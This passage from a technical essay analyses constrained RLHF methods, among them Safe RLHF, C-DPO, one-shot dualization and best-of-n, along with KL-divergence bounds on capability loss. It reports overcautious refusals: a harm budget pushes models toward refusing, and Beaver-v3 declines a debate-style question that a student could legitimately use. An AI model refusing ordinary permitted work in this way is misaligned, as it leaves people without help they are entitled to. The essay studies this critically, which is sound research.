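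### Updating the policy and the multiplier together

Safe RLHF adjusts λ while the policy is still learning. It alternates PPO updates of the policy with the update

log λ_new = log λ + α·λ·(average cost − τ)

where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

In this implementation λ also changes the strength of the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward, add the other half to the cost, and divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. Some algebra shows that, at a given λ, this pushes the policy toward

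π_ref(y|x)·exp(2·(r − λc)/(β·(1 + λ))), normalized

which is the solution for a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. In the three-answer example with a budget of 0.1, these updates could settle only at λ ≈ 6.8. Helpfulness would be 0.64 instead of 0.80, because the effective KL coefficient would be 3.9 instead of 1.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. They trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3, and collected new preferences and fitted new reward and cost models in each round. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The KL coefficient was 0.1 throughout, and the limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the later KL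 penalties did not measure divergence from Alpaca-7B.

On test prompts that included attacks and requests from all 14 harm categories, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In Elo ratings from human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

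There was therefore no helpfulness tax relative to Alpaca-7B. But Alpaca-7B had not yet had preference training, so the comparison doesn't show how much more helpful the model could have become without a harm limit, which corresponds to the 0.73 in the three-answer example.

Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with training on r − νc, using seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high or low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since the solution to the constrained problem is also the solution for a fixed weight equal to the final λ. The advantage may have come from gaps between the weights tested, from the course of training, or from the changing KL coefficient.

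### Finding the multiplier by repeated training

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Its method, C-DPO, starts with a value of λ and relabels the preference data by choosing the winner of each pair at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from r − λc. DPO on the relabeled data then approximates π_λ. The average cost of the resulting model gives the slope of the dual, which determines the next λ, and the process repeats.

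They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, sampling five responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and scoring them with reward and cost models:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
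| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The limit on average cost was 0. The model with λ = 0.4 narrowly met it and scored 1.90 units lower on reward than DPO for helpfulness. Beaver-v1 was far less helpful than either C-DPO model, but it was safer than the limit required and was built on Alpaca-7B instead of Llama-2-7B. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that C-DPO is the better method.

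These results also allow a rough check of the theory. If both C-DPO models were exact solutions with the same β, going from λ = 0.4 to λ = 1 should lower the regularized reward by between 0.4 and 1 for each unit of cost removed. The plain reward fell by only 0.15 per unit. A rise in divergence could explain the difference, or training may not have reached the intended tilts. The table doesn't include divergences, so we can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

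### Solving the dual before training

C-DPO needs a new training run for every value of λ it tries. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the fact that the dual depends only on the reference policy and the scores. The method samples responses from the reference policy, scores each for reward and cost, and minimizes the estimated dual numerically to find λ. It then trains the model once, with λ fixed. The same scored samples can be reused for other budgets and other values of β.

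They state the limit as a minimum improvement over the reference instead of an absolute cost. In the three-answer example, the reference has a cost of 0.3, so a budget of 0.1 is equivalent to a required improvement of 0.2. Adding a constant to every cost for a prompt doesn't change the improvement, so this form makes sense even for cost models trained only on comparisons.

Huang, Li and colleagues tested a version called MoCAN on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, solved the dual problem to find λ for each of eight required improvements in average safety score, from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained a model with DPO at each λ. The safety improvements of the trained models were close to the predictions. This shows that the method can control the cost model's average score, but it doesn't show that the score tracks harm.

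With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of Beaver-v1 and of DPO trained for helpfulness or safety alone. A second version, PECAN, replaces the separate reward and cost models with two DPO models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, and uses their log ratios to the reference model as scores. It did slightly worse than MoCAN, which the researchers attribute mainly to inaccurate log ratios.

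The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimated λ settled with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably the same limitation that affects estimates of the reward–KL frontier, where a pool of n responses can't represent a divergence above log n. A small pool may contain few responses that are both safe and useful, so the search has to raise λ further to meet the limit.

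Huang, Li and colleagues also point out that C-DPO's update is flawed because it allows λ to become negative. In the three-answer example, the unconstrained cost of 0.65 is already within a budget of 0.8, so λ should be zero. Without a floor at zero, the search would continue to λ = −0.79, and training would reward harm until 80% of the answers were harmful.

### Oscillating multipliers

Solving the dual first assumes that training can produce the tilted policy, which a neural network may be unable to represent. Alternating between updates to the policy and λ doesn't require this assumption, but it may never converge. λ rises while the policy exceeds its harm budget. By the time the policy is safe enough, λ may be too high, so the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls too far, and the policy starts giving harmful answers again.

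*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player chooses u to maximize u·v and the other chooses v to minimize it. The solution is u = v = 0. If both players repeatedly take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 rounds as the players circle outward. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the average of their choices, weighted by step size, approaches the solution, although the players keep circling it. But developers deploy the final model from training rather than an average.

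This game exaggerates the danger because it has no counterpart to the KL penalty. If the first player's objective also includes a penalty of β·u²/2, with β below 2, the same updates converge whenever the step size α is smaller than β. A weaker penalty therefore requires smaller steps. Real training has other sources of instability, because the policy's parameters affect its probabilities in complicated ways and every average is estimated from samples.

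Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, in which each step makes a trial change to the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values to compute the real change. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum when training can adjust the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent the policies involved.

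The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response a probability above some positive minimum. A language model with a finite set of responses meets the last requirement, but the minimum may be smaller than e⁻¹⁰⁰ for long responses. If the speed of convergence depends on that minimum, the theorem may guarantee little in practice.

### Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

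*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives a test for whether a strictly feasible policy exists when the true scores are unknown, using only existing data. The paper maximizes the welfare of one group of users while guaranteeing a minimum average welfare to a second, protected group. This constraint has the same form as a harm budget if cost is negative welfare. The test takes the policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimated welfare for the protected group, and subtracts an upper bound on the estimation error from that policy's estimated welfare. If the result still exceeds the required minimum, Slater's condition holds with high probability.

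Latham and Moharrami also bound how much the policy obtained by solving the estimated dual can violate the constraints, and they offer a conservative variant with certified feasibility. They make the strong assumptions that each true reward is a linear function of known features, that the reference policy can produce every answer, and that the algorithm can compute averages under the tilted policy exactly. They acknowledge that the last requirement is substantial for unrestricted text.

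The amount of data needed can also be very large. If rewards lie between −B and B, the basic error bound contains the factor 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), because comparisons between answers with very different rewards almost always come out the same way and so reveal little about the size of the gap. To keep the bound fixed, the number of comparisons must grow with the square of this factor, so raising B from 1 to 5 requires about five million times as many. The paper includes a refined bound, but the basic one suggests that scores with a wide range, such as the costs in the C-DPO experiment, may be hard to certify.

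### Using the multiplier without training

Chittepu and colleagues apply the constraint during generation, without changing the model's parameters. Their method, LARA, estimates λ from a small set of prompts and sampled responses, then uses r − λc as the reward in an existing procedure such as best-of-n. In their experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-n performed best among the generation-time procedures and came close to methods that retrain the model.

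The λ that makes the exponential tilt meet a budget may not make best-of-n meet it, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. The expected-cost interpretation of λ has nevertheless been described as exact for best-of-n. In the three-answer example, a budget of 0.5 gives λ = 0.60. The harmful answer then has a combined score of 1.40, the highest of the three, so best-of-4 returns it unless all four draws miss it, which happens only 24% of the time. The expected cost is therefore 0.76. With a budget of 0.1, λ is 2.80 and the harmful answer ranks last. Best-of-4 then returns it only 0.8% of the time, far less than the budget allows. A developer using best-of-n would therefore have to measure the cost at the chosen n.

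Chittepu and colleagues call their method a heuristic when it is applied to procedures that adjust the probability of each token in turn, because computing the exact probability of the next token would require averaging over every possible continuation.

### Errors in the cost model

A policy can meet its measured budget while causing more harm than the budget allows. Suppose the cost model fails to detect one in ten of the harmful answers in the three-answer example and gives them a cost of 0. The reference produces these undetected answers 3% of the time, and training without a limit would raise this rate to 6.5%. Training with a measured budget of 0.1 raises it to 14%, because the undetected answers keep their high reward and incur no penalty. The true rate of harm is then 24%. A measured budget of zero would eliminate all the harmful answers the cost model detects but raise the rate of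 undetected ones to 15%.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 70.4% of pairs by harmfulness.

Huang, Li and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the cost model's estimate of the difference between two reference responses. With high probability, the true improvement in average cost over the reference falls short of the required one by at most

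ε·(1 + √(1 + χ²))/√2

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the reference. In the example with overlooked answers, ε is 0.24 and χ² is 0.71, so the bound is 0.39. The actual shortfall is 0.11.

### Refusals that satisfy the budget

In the three-answer example, a model that refuses every request has a cost of zero and so satisfies any budget. Only the reward and the KL penalty favor useful answers over refusals. Useful answers and refusals have the same cost, so λ doesn't change their relative probabilities. Refusals therefore receive about a third of the probability taken from the harmful answer, and they rise from 12% to 30% as the budget tightens to 0.1.

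Refusals can also offset the cost of harmful answers if their own cost is negative, as it can be in Safe RLHF. Suppose the refusal had a cost of −1 instead of 0. With a budget of 0.1, the optimal policy would give the harmful answer 40% of the time, the useful one 30% of the time and the refusal 30% of the time. Its expected cost would be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is within the budget even though the policy gives the harmful answer more often than the reference does.

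Examples published by Dai and colleagues show how refusals can replace answers to debatable questions. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several, while Beaver-v3 declined. They count Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack on the model, but a student preparing for a debate might have found it useful.

### Harm hidden by an average

A limit on average cost can also allow severe harm on particular prompts. Suppose that one prompt in ten offers the three answers above and the others never lead to harm. The unconstrained policy has an average cost of 0.065, which is within a budget of 0.1, so the correct λ is zero and the model gives the harmful answer 65% of the time on the dangerous prompts. If such prompts became three times as common after deployment, the average cost would rise to 0.19 without any change in the policy. Latham and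 Moharrami state that their guarantee covers only an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not individual prompts, individual responses or a change in that distribution.

The C-DPO results suggest that this is a practical problem. The model with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs were roughly normal, about 49% of its responses would have a positive cost and so count as unsafe, compared with 22% for λ = 1. Liu and colleagues note that their objective controls the expected cost but takes little account of its variance.

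Later work tries to make the requirement stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Chittepu and colleagues describe that work as replacing the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and response, counting a response as safe only if its cost is at most zero. This is close to what Dai and colleagues originally wanted. In the three-answer example, applying that standard to every response would remove the harmful answer, reduce helpfulness to 0.67 and raise the divergence to 0.48 nats.

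## Turning a divergence budget into a claim about capability

A reward measures what people prefer and a cost measures harm, but neither necessarily measures capabilities such as long division. Measuring capability requires a separate score, g(x,y), which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and something in between for partial credit. A policy's average score is its accuracy. Beirami and colleagues write that a small divergence implies that capabilities survive, which in effect means that accuracy can't fall far while KL(π‖π_ref) is small. This is provably true at a few hundredths of a nat, on the prompts that enter the divergence, but there is almost no guarantee at the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

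### The largest possible loss

The link between divergence and accuracy runs through the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. For a single prompt it equals

TV(π, π_ref) = ½·Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no responses in common. Accuracy falls the most if all of that probability moves from correct answers to wrong ones, so the loss of accuracy is at most TV.

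Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), and therefore

E_ref[g] − E_π[g] ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2)

Applying the square-root bound on reward to the failure rate, 1 − g, with σ = ½ gives the same result. The bound still holds after averaging over prompts because the square root is concave. Mroueh mentions that Pinsker's inequality quickly gives a square-root law for bounded rewards, but sets it aside because learned rewards are usually unbounded. A capability score is bounded, so that objection doesn't apply here.

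The inequality limits the loss to 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats and to 22 at 0.1 nats. The limit reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so the inequality does not constrain the loss at or above that divergence.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does better at large divergences:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 however large the divergence becomes. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that it is tighter than Pinsker's inequality above 1.594 nats and looser below. But the improvement has little practical use. The bound limits the accuracy loss to 93 percentage points at 2 nats and 99.98 at 8 nats. At 8 nats, even if the reference model never made a mistake, the tuned model would be guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.02%.

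### Taking the starting accuracy into account

Neither inequality uses the accuracy of the reference, and including it gives a sharper bound. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Let p be the reference's accuracy and q the new policy's, and write π⁺ and π⁻ for a policy's distributions over its right answers and over its wrong ones. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = kl(q,p) + q·KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − q)·KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

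where kl(q,p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the divergence between two biased coins. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this decomposition for the reversed divergence, and the same algebra works in both directions.

Accuracy has changed only if the first term, kl(q,p), is above zero. The other two terms measure changes in which right answers and which wrong answers the policy gives. They can't be negative, so kl(q,p) is at most the total divergence, and the smallest q that satisfies this is the lowest accuracy possible at that divergence. A policy can reach this minimum by shifting probability from right answers to wrong ones while keeping the proportions within each group, so no tighter bound can be derived from p and the divergence alone.

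q has no closed-form formula, but it is easy to compute numerically. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends this numerical inversion because it gives tighter bounds than Pinsker's inequality and its refinements. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) also proves a refined Pinsker inequality and an improved Bretagnolle–Huber inequality by reducing the problem to two outcomes.

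| Divergence in nats | Largest loss in points, Pinsker | Largest loss in points, Bretagnolle–Huber | Lowest accuracy, starting from 60% | Lowest accuracy, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 53.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 30.8 | 37.8% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 12.0% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 70.7 | 79.5 | 0% | 64.3% |
| 2 | no limit | 93.0 | 0% | 41.9% |
| 4 | no limit | 99.1 | 0% | 7.4% |
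| 8 | no limit | 99.98 | 0% | 0% |

If the reference is right 60% of the time, the tuned policy's accuracy can fall to zero at a divergence of 0.92 nats. This is −log 0.4, the divergence of a policy that gives only the reference's wrong answers. If the reference is right 99% of the time, falling to zero takes 4.61 nats. A budget of 8 nats guarantees some accuracy only if the reference is wrong less than about once in 3,000 tries.

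### Why a large divergence doesn't prove a loss

These results all limit how much accuracy can fall, but they don't show that it does. For example, the policy that opens every answer with a stock sentence stays as accurate as before, because all of its 4.61 nats are in the last two terms of the decomposition.

A change in accuracy does imply a minimum divergence. If accuracy on a test drops from 60% to 50%, the policy must have diverged from the reference by at least 0.02 nats on that test's prompts, and going from 1% to perfect accuracy takes at least 4.61 nats. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues qualitatively that reinforcement learning under a strong KL constraint can't search freely over all possible responses, although a rare response with a high reward can still become common. It reserves the term "capability creation"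 for training that explores outside what the reference is likely to produce.

The penalty can therefore limit gains in accuracy as well as losses. Suppose the reward is correctness itself, the reference is right 60% of the time, and β is 1. The exponential tilt then has an accuracy of 80.3%, although 100% would maximize the reward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proves that such a gap remains whenever the reference is imperfect, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL.

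### A stronger guarantee for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, so the same limit holds for any set of responses, including the set of all failures. The KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reference does something disastrous once in a million responses. Best-of-64 does it at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model scores the disaster highest. The formula for best-of-64 gives a divergence of 3.17 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could produce the disaster 27% of the time.

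A slightly better version of this argument applies to accuracy. If each draw is right with probability p, best-of-n can return a wrong answer only when at least one of its n draws is wrong, so its accuracy is at least pⁿ. With p at 99%, best-of-16 is right at least 85.1% of the time, whereas its divergence of 1.84 nats would by itself allow accuracy as low as 45.3%. The guarantee is much weaker for a less reliable model. With p at 60%, it is only 13% for best-of-4.

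The worst case occurs when the reward model prefers every wrong answer to every right one, and the loss is then p − pⁿ. Mroueh bounds the total variation distance of best-of-n by

n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

which is exactly the largest value that p − pⁿ can take. It limits the loss to 47 points at n = 4, where Pinsker's inequality gives 56, and to 92 points at n = 64, where Pinsker's inequality gives no limit.

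These guarantees don't extend to trained policies, even those trained to imitate best-of-n, because a network that only approximates best-of-n can make some responses more than n times as likely. The exact tilt makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely, where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, which is too large to protect against any but the rarest failures.

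### What decides the direction of the change

The bounds allow for a policy that seeks out wrong answers. Preference training instead moves probability toward whatever the reward favors, and for the exact tilt we can calculate the effect on accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, on every prompt,

E_{π_β}[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)/Z)

The tilt multiplies the probability of each response by the weight exp(r/β)/Z, so the new accuracy is the average of the product of g and the weight under the reference. The weights average 1 under the reference, so the old accuracy equals the average of g multiplied by the average weight. The new accuracy minus the old is therefore, by definition, the covariance of g and the weight under the reference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the result to study proxy and gold rewards, but the proof works for any second score.

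When β is large, the weight is approximately 1 + (r − E_ref[r])/β, and the change in accuracy becomes

Cov_ref(g, r)/β

Whether accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on the reference model. If its correct answers tend to earn higher rewards than its wrong ones, a little preference training makes it more accurate. If they tend to earn lower rewards, the same training makes it less accurate, which is the alignment tax. The KL divergence is the same in both cases if the distribution of rewards is the same.

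This approximation also shows how pessimistic the bounds are. Let ρ be the correlation between reward and correctness under the reference, and σ_g the standard deviation of g. The divergence of a weak tilt is about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so the change in accuracy is about

ρ·σ_g·√(2·KL)

At 60% accuracy, σ_g is 0.49, and a divergence of 0.01 nats changes accuracy by 6.9 points times ρ. A correlation of −1 gives almost exactly the worst case in the table, a fall from 60% to 53%. A correlation of −0.1 would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points.

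Under a stronger tilt, the sign can change. Suppose half of the reference's answers are correct and have a reward of 1. Another 45% are wrong and have a reward of 0, and the last 5% are wrong but written so confidently that they have a reward of 2. The covariance of g and r is 0.2, which predicts a gain. Accuracy does rise at first, from 50% to 62% at β = 1, but it falls to 54% at β = 0.5 and to 6% at β = 0.2, where most answers are confident mistakes. The rate at which accuracy changes with 1/β is always the covariance of g and r under the current tilted policy, so the correlation in the reference model is a reliable guide only to the start of training.

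A developer can estimate the full effect before training by also checking the correctness of the samples used to estimate the frontier, though the result is as unreliable at small β as the frontier estimate.

### Removing unsafe answers from a model that is right 60% of the time

Suppose a reference model, on every prompt, solves the task 60% of the time and gives an unsafe response 10% of the time. A safety reward with a very small β removes the unsafe responses and scales up the rest. As in the earlier example of a model that is safe nine times in ten, this uses −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, of KL divergence.

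Removing the 10 unsafe responses from every 100 leaves 90. If all 10 were correct, 50 of the remaining 90 are correct, and accuracy falls from 60% to 55.6%. If all 10 were wrong, the 60 correct responses remain, and accuracy rises to 66.7%. Accuracy doesn't change if 60% of the unsafe responses are correct, the same share as among all responses.

Both extremes are realistic. An answer to a request for malware is dangerous because the code works, so removing such answers removes correct ones. An answer to a question about drug doses may be dangerous because it is wrong, in which case safety training makes the model more accurate. The divergence is 0.105 nats in both cases. The divergence bound allows accuracy to fall as low as 37%, so it is little help in distinguishing a loss of 4.4 points from a gain of 6.7.

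Total variation gives a tighter limit here than the divergence does. Removing the unsafe responses moves exactly 10% of the probability, so accuracy can't fall by more than 10 points, while applying Pinsker's inequality to the divergence gives a limit of 23 points. Total variation is generally hard to compute for a language model, but here it is the fraction of responses that the policy has to stop giving.

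These figures also depend on where the removed probability goes. The tilt spreads it over all the safe responses in proportion to their reference probabilities. Suppose instead that training turns every unsafe response into a refusal, which counts as wrong, and that the reference already refused 1% of the time. Refusals rise to 11%, and the divergence is 0.264 nats. Accuracy is then 50% if the unsafe responses were correct and 60% if they were wrong, both about 6 points below the tilt. This loss comes from replacing unsafe answers with refusals instead of with the model's other answers, and safety doesn't require it, since the two policies are equally safe.

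### Prompts that the average leaves out

So far the divergence and the accuracy have referred to the same prompts, but developers usually penalize divergence on the training prompts and worry about ability on other prompts. Beirami and colleagues note that their theory treats each prompt separately, while in practice the problem can be solved only on average over a set of prompts. Mroueh's formula for the optimal policy holds only "almost surely", so it need not hold on prompts that the training distribution never produces.

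That exemption is a serious gap. A policy could copy the reference exactly on every training prompt and answer every other prompt with gibberish. Its measured divergence would be zero, but it would have lost every ability that the training prompts don't exercise. No value of β would prevent this, because β multiplies a divergence of zero. A real network is unlikely to behave this way, since what it learns on some prompts tends to carry over to others. But that protection comes from how networks generalize, which the theory of the frontier doesn't describe.

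Prompts that are rare in training have only slightly more protection. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are arithmetic problems that the reference solves 60% of the time, and the new policy always gets them wrong. It diverges by 0.92 nats on those prompts, which adds only 0.009 nats to the average. Average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, so the bound on it still holds, but that bound doesn't apply to accuracy on arithmetic alone.

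If no prompt is more than M times as common in the benchmark as in training, the average divergence on the benchmark is at most M times the training average. With M = 100, a training average of 0.01 nats limits the benchmark average to 1 nat, which would still allow a model's accuracy to fall from 60% to 0%. If the benchmark contains prompts that never occur in training, no finite M exists and this bound does not apply.

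Measuring the divergence on the benchmark's own prompts is of little use as a remedy, because anyone who has the benchmark can measure accuracy directly. Divergence is more useful for prompts without an answer key, because computing it takes only the two models' probabilities.

### Losses that the ideal solution would not cause

In the exact solution, each prompt's optimal policy is unaffected by the rewards for other prompts, so rewarding more courteous replies to complaints has no effect on answers to arithmetic problems. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the weight exp(r/β)/Z is 1 for all of them, and the optimal policy is the same as the reference however small β is.

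A neural network, however, uses the same parameters to reply to complaints and to solve arithmetic problems, so an update aimed at one also changes the other. If a model gets worse on prompts where the reward is constant, the loss must come from these shared parameters or from training that has missed the optimum in some other way. This loss isn't part of the trade-off that the frontier describes, and a better training method could in principle avoid it. But a learned reward may vary where one would expect it to be constant. If a reward model has learned to give long explanations higher scores, for example, it will rate some answers to an arithmetic problem above others, and the tilt itself will change the answers.

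*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* addresses such interference by applying its penalty to a separate set of prompts, chosen to represent abilities worth keeping. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt several times, and an automatic checker discards the wrong answers. The method, CoKL, then penalizes KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), which measures how much the relative probabilities of the correct answers have changed. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it does not discourage the model from unlearning its old mistakes.

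Choosing the prompts separately deals with the gap in the average, but the penalty alone doesn't protect accuracy. If a model's accuracy on the old tasks fell from 60% to 1% and its few remaining correct answers kept their original proportions, the ideal CoKL penalty would be zero. The paper's theorem that the optimal policy is always correct assumes the reward for correctness covers the same prompts as the penalty. That assumption fails when the penalty applies to old tasks and the reward to new ones. The practical version has a partial safeguard. When none of the model's sampled answers to an old prompt is correct, one of the update's two terms drops out and the other trains the model to imitate the reference's correct answers. This happens more often as accuracy falls.

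### The KL penalty as a second training task

There is a more optimistic argument, and it is the one that Beirami and colleagues cite as a theoretical analysis. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, argue that the penalty makes preference training a form of multi-task training, in which the model keeps practicing its earlier task while it learns the new one. If that is right, the penalty protects abilities that the reward leaves out, provided the earlier task exercised them. (They want the penalty to apply to the model itself, even when users will see only the output of best-of-n, because the model should stay suitable for other uses.)

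Their proof concerns log-linear models, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x,y) − A(θ;x))

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and response, θ is a list of adjustable weights, and A makes the probabilities sum to 1. Supervised training first chooses θ to make a set of example answers as probable as possible, which produces the reference policy. Preference training then minimizes

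KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − E_{π_θ}[r]/β

By the theorem, the same θ would minimize the supervised loss minus E_{π_θ}[r]/β. The two usual safeguards against forgetting would then be equivalent: adding a KL penalty would have the same effect as mixing the supervised examples back into preference training, without the need to store them.

At the supervised optimum, the reference's responses have the same average features as the example answers. In a log-linear model, the log probability of a response depends on the response only through its features, so its average over the reference's responses equals its average over the examples. The supervised loss therefore differs from a KL divergence by only a constant.

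However, that divergence is KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the reverse of the one in the theorem. The proof starts from the usual penalty and then substitutes the formula for the reversed one, but the two penalties generally lead to different solutions. The model that is safe nine times in ten is log-linear, with a single feature that marks safe answers. At β = 1, the usual penalty leads to a safety rate of 96.1%, while mixing in the supervised examples leads to 94.9%. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but reversing the penalty makes it true.

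The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. At β = 10, for example, the two safety rates are 90.86% and 90.83%. The multi-task interpretation is therefore a good approximation for small divergences, where Pinsker's inequality already gives some protection against capability loss, but it is unsupported for larger ones.

The direction of the divergence also affects how much accuracy a policy can lose. If the reference sometimes answers correctly, a policy that never does has infinite reversed divergence from it, so a finite budget always preserves some accuracy, though possibly not much. With a budget of 2 nats of reversed divergence, a model that started at 60% accuracy could fall to 1.2%. Under the usual divergence, it could fall to zero with a budget of 0.92 nats.

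Even the corrected theorem relies on assumptions that large language models don't meet. The features must stay fixed, but training a neural network usually changes them. Supervised training must have reached its exact optimum, or the average features may not match. Both stages must also draw their prompts from the same distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee for prompts outside it. Suppose a model learned French translation in pretraining and the supervised examples contain none. Mixing those examples back in would not give the model practice at translation, and neither would the penalty that the theorem treats as equivalent to mixing.

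## Checking the account against measured capability loss

When InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell, Ouyang and colleagues tried mixing pretraining data into the preference training. Their results don't directly test whether divergence predicts lost ability, because the scores and the divergence are measured from different baselines. Later experiments measure both from the same starting model. Some also test whether a model could have kept more ability at the same level of alignment. If it could, the observed tax was larger than necessary.

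### Benchmark scores as the reward rises

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-reward response to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They measured the tax against the instruction-tuned model, which was also the reference policy.

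As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. An exponential tilt can produce such a reversal, as in the earlier example with confident mistakes. But the training prompts came from a different dataset, so the changes also depended on how the network generalized.

Lin and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the loss, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters. All of them preserved some ability but lowered the reward. The best trade-off usually came from weight averaging, which sets every parameter to

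(1 − α)·(its value before preference training) + α·(its value afterwards)

Weight averaging also did much better than PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients preserved more ability, but the averaged models kept more than the PPO models at the same reward. With coefficients below 0.05, the PPO model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, typically by suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. The comparison therefore covers the KL penalty only as optimized by PPO, which can fall well short of the reward–KL frontier. The comparison also plots benchmark scores against reward instead of divergence, so it doesn't show whether the averaged models lost less ability because they had diverged less.

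Mixing in pretraining text worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common sense and translation. The largest mixture contained four times as much pretraining text as preference data. By the paper's token counts, that is 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the pretraining data (the paper reports 0.03%). Lin and colleagues suggest that such a small sample may leave out many of the abilities worth preserving.

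### Weight averaging and a larger KL coefficient

In the ideal case, weight averaging has no advantage over a larger KL coefficient. Suppose the model is log-linear, with fixed features, and preference training reaches the exact tilt. Averaging the weights then averages the log probabilities, apart from normalization, and gives a policy proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1−α)·π_β(y)^α ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(α·r(y)/β)

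Averaging gives the tilt with coefficient β/α, so it only moves the policy back along the frontier toward the reference. The advantage Lin and colleagues measured must come from something the ideal case leaves out, such as features that change during training or PPO's failure to reach the tilt.

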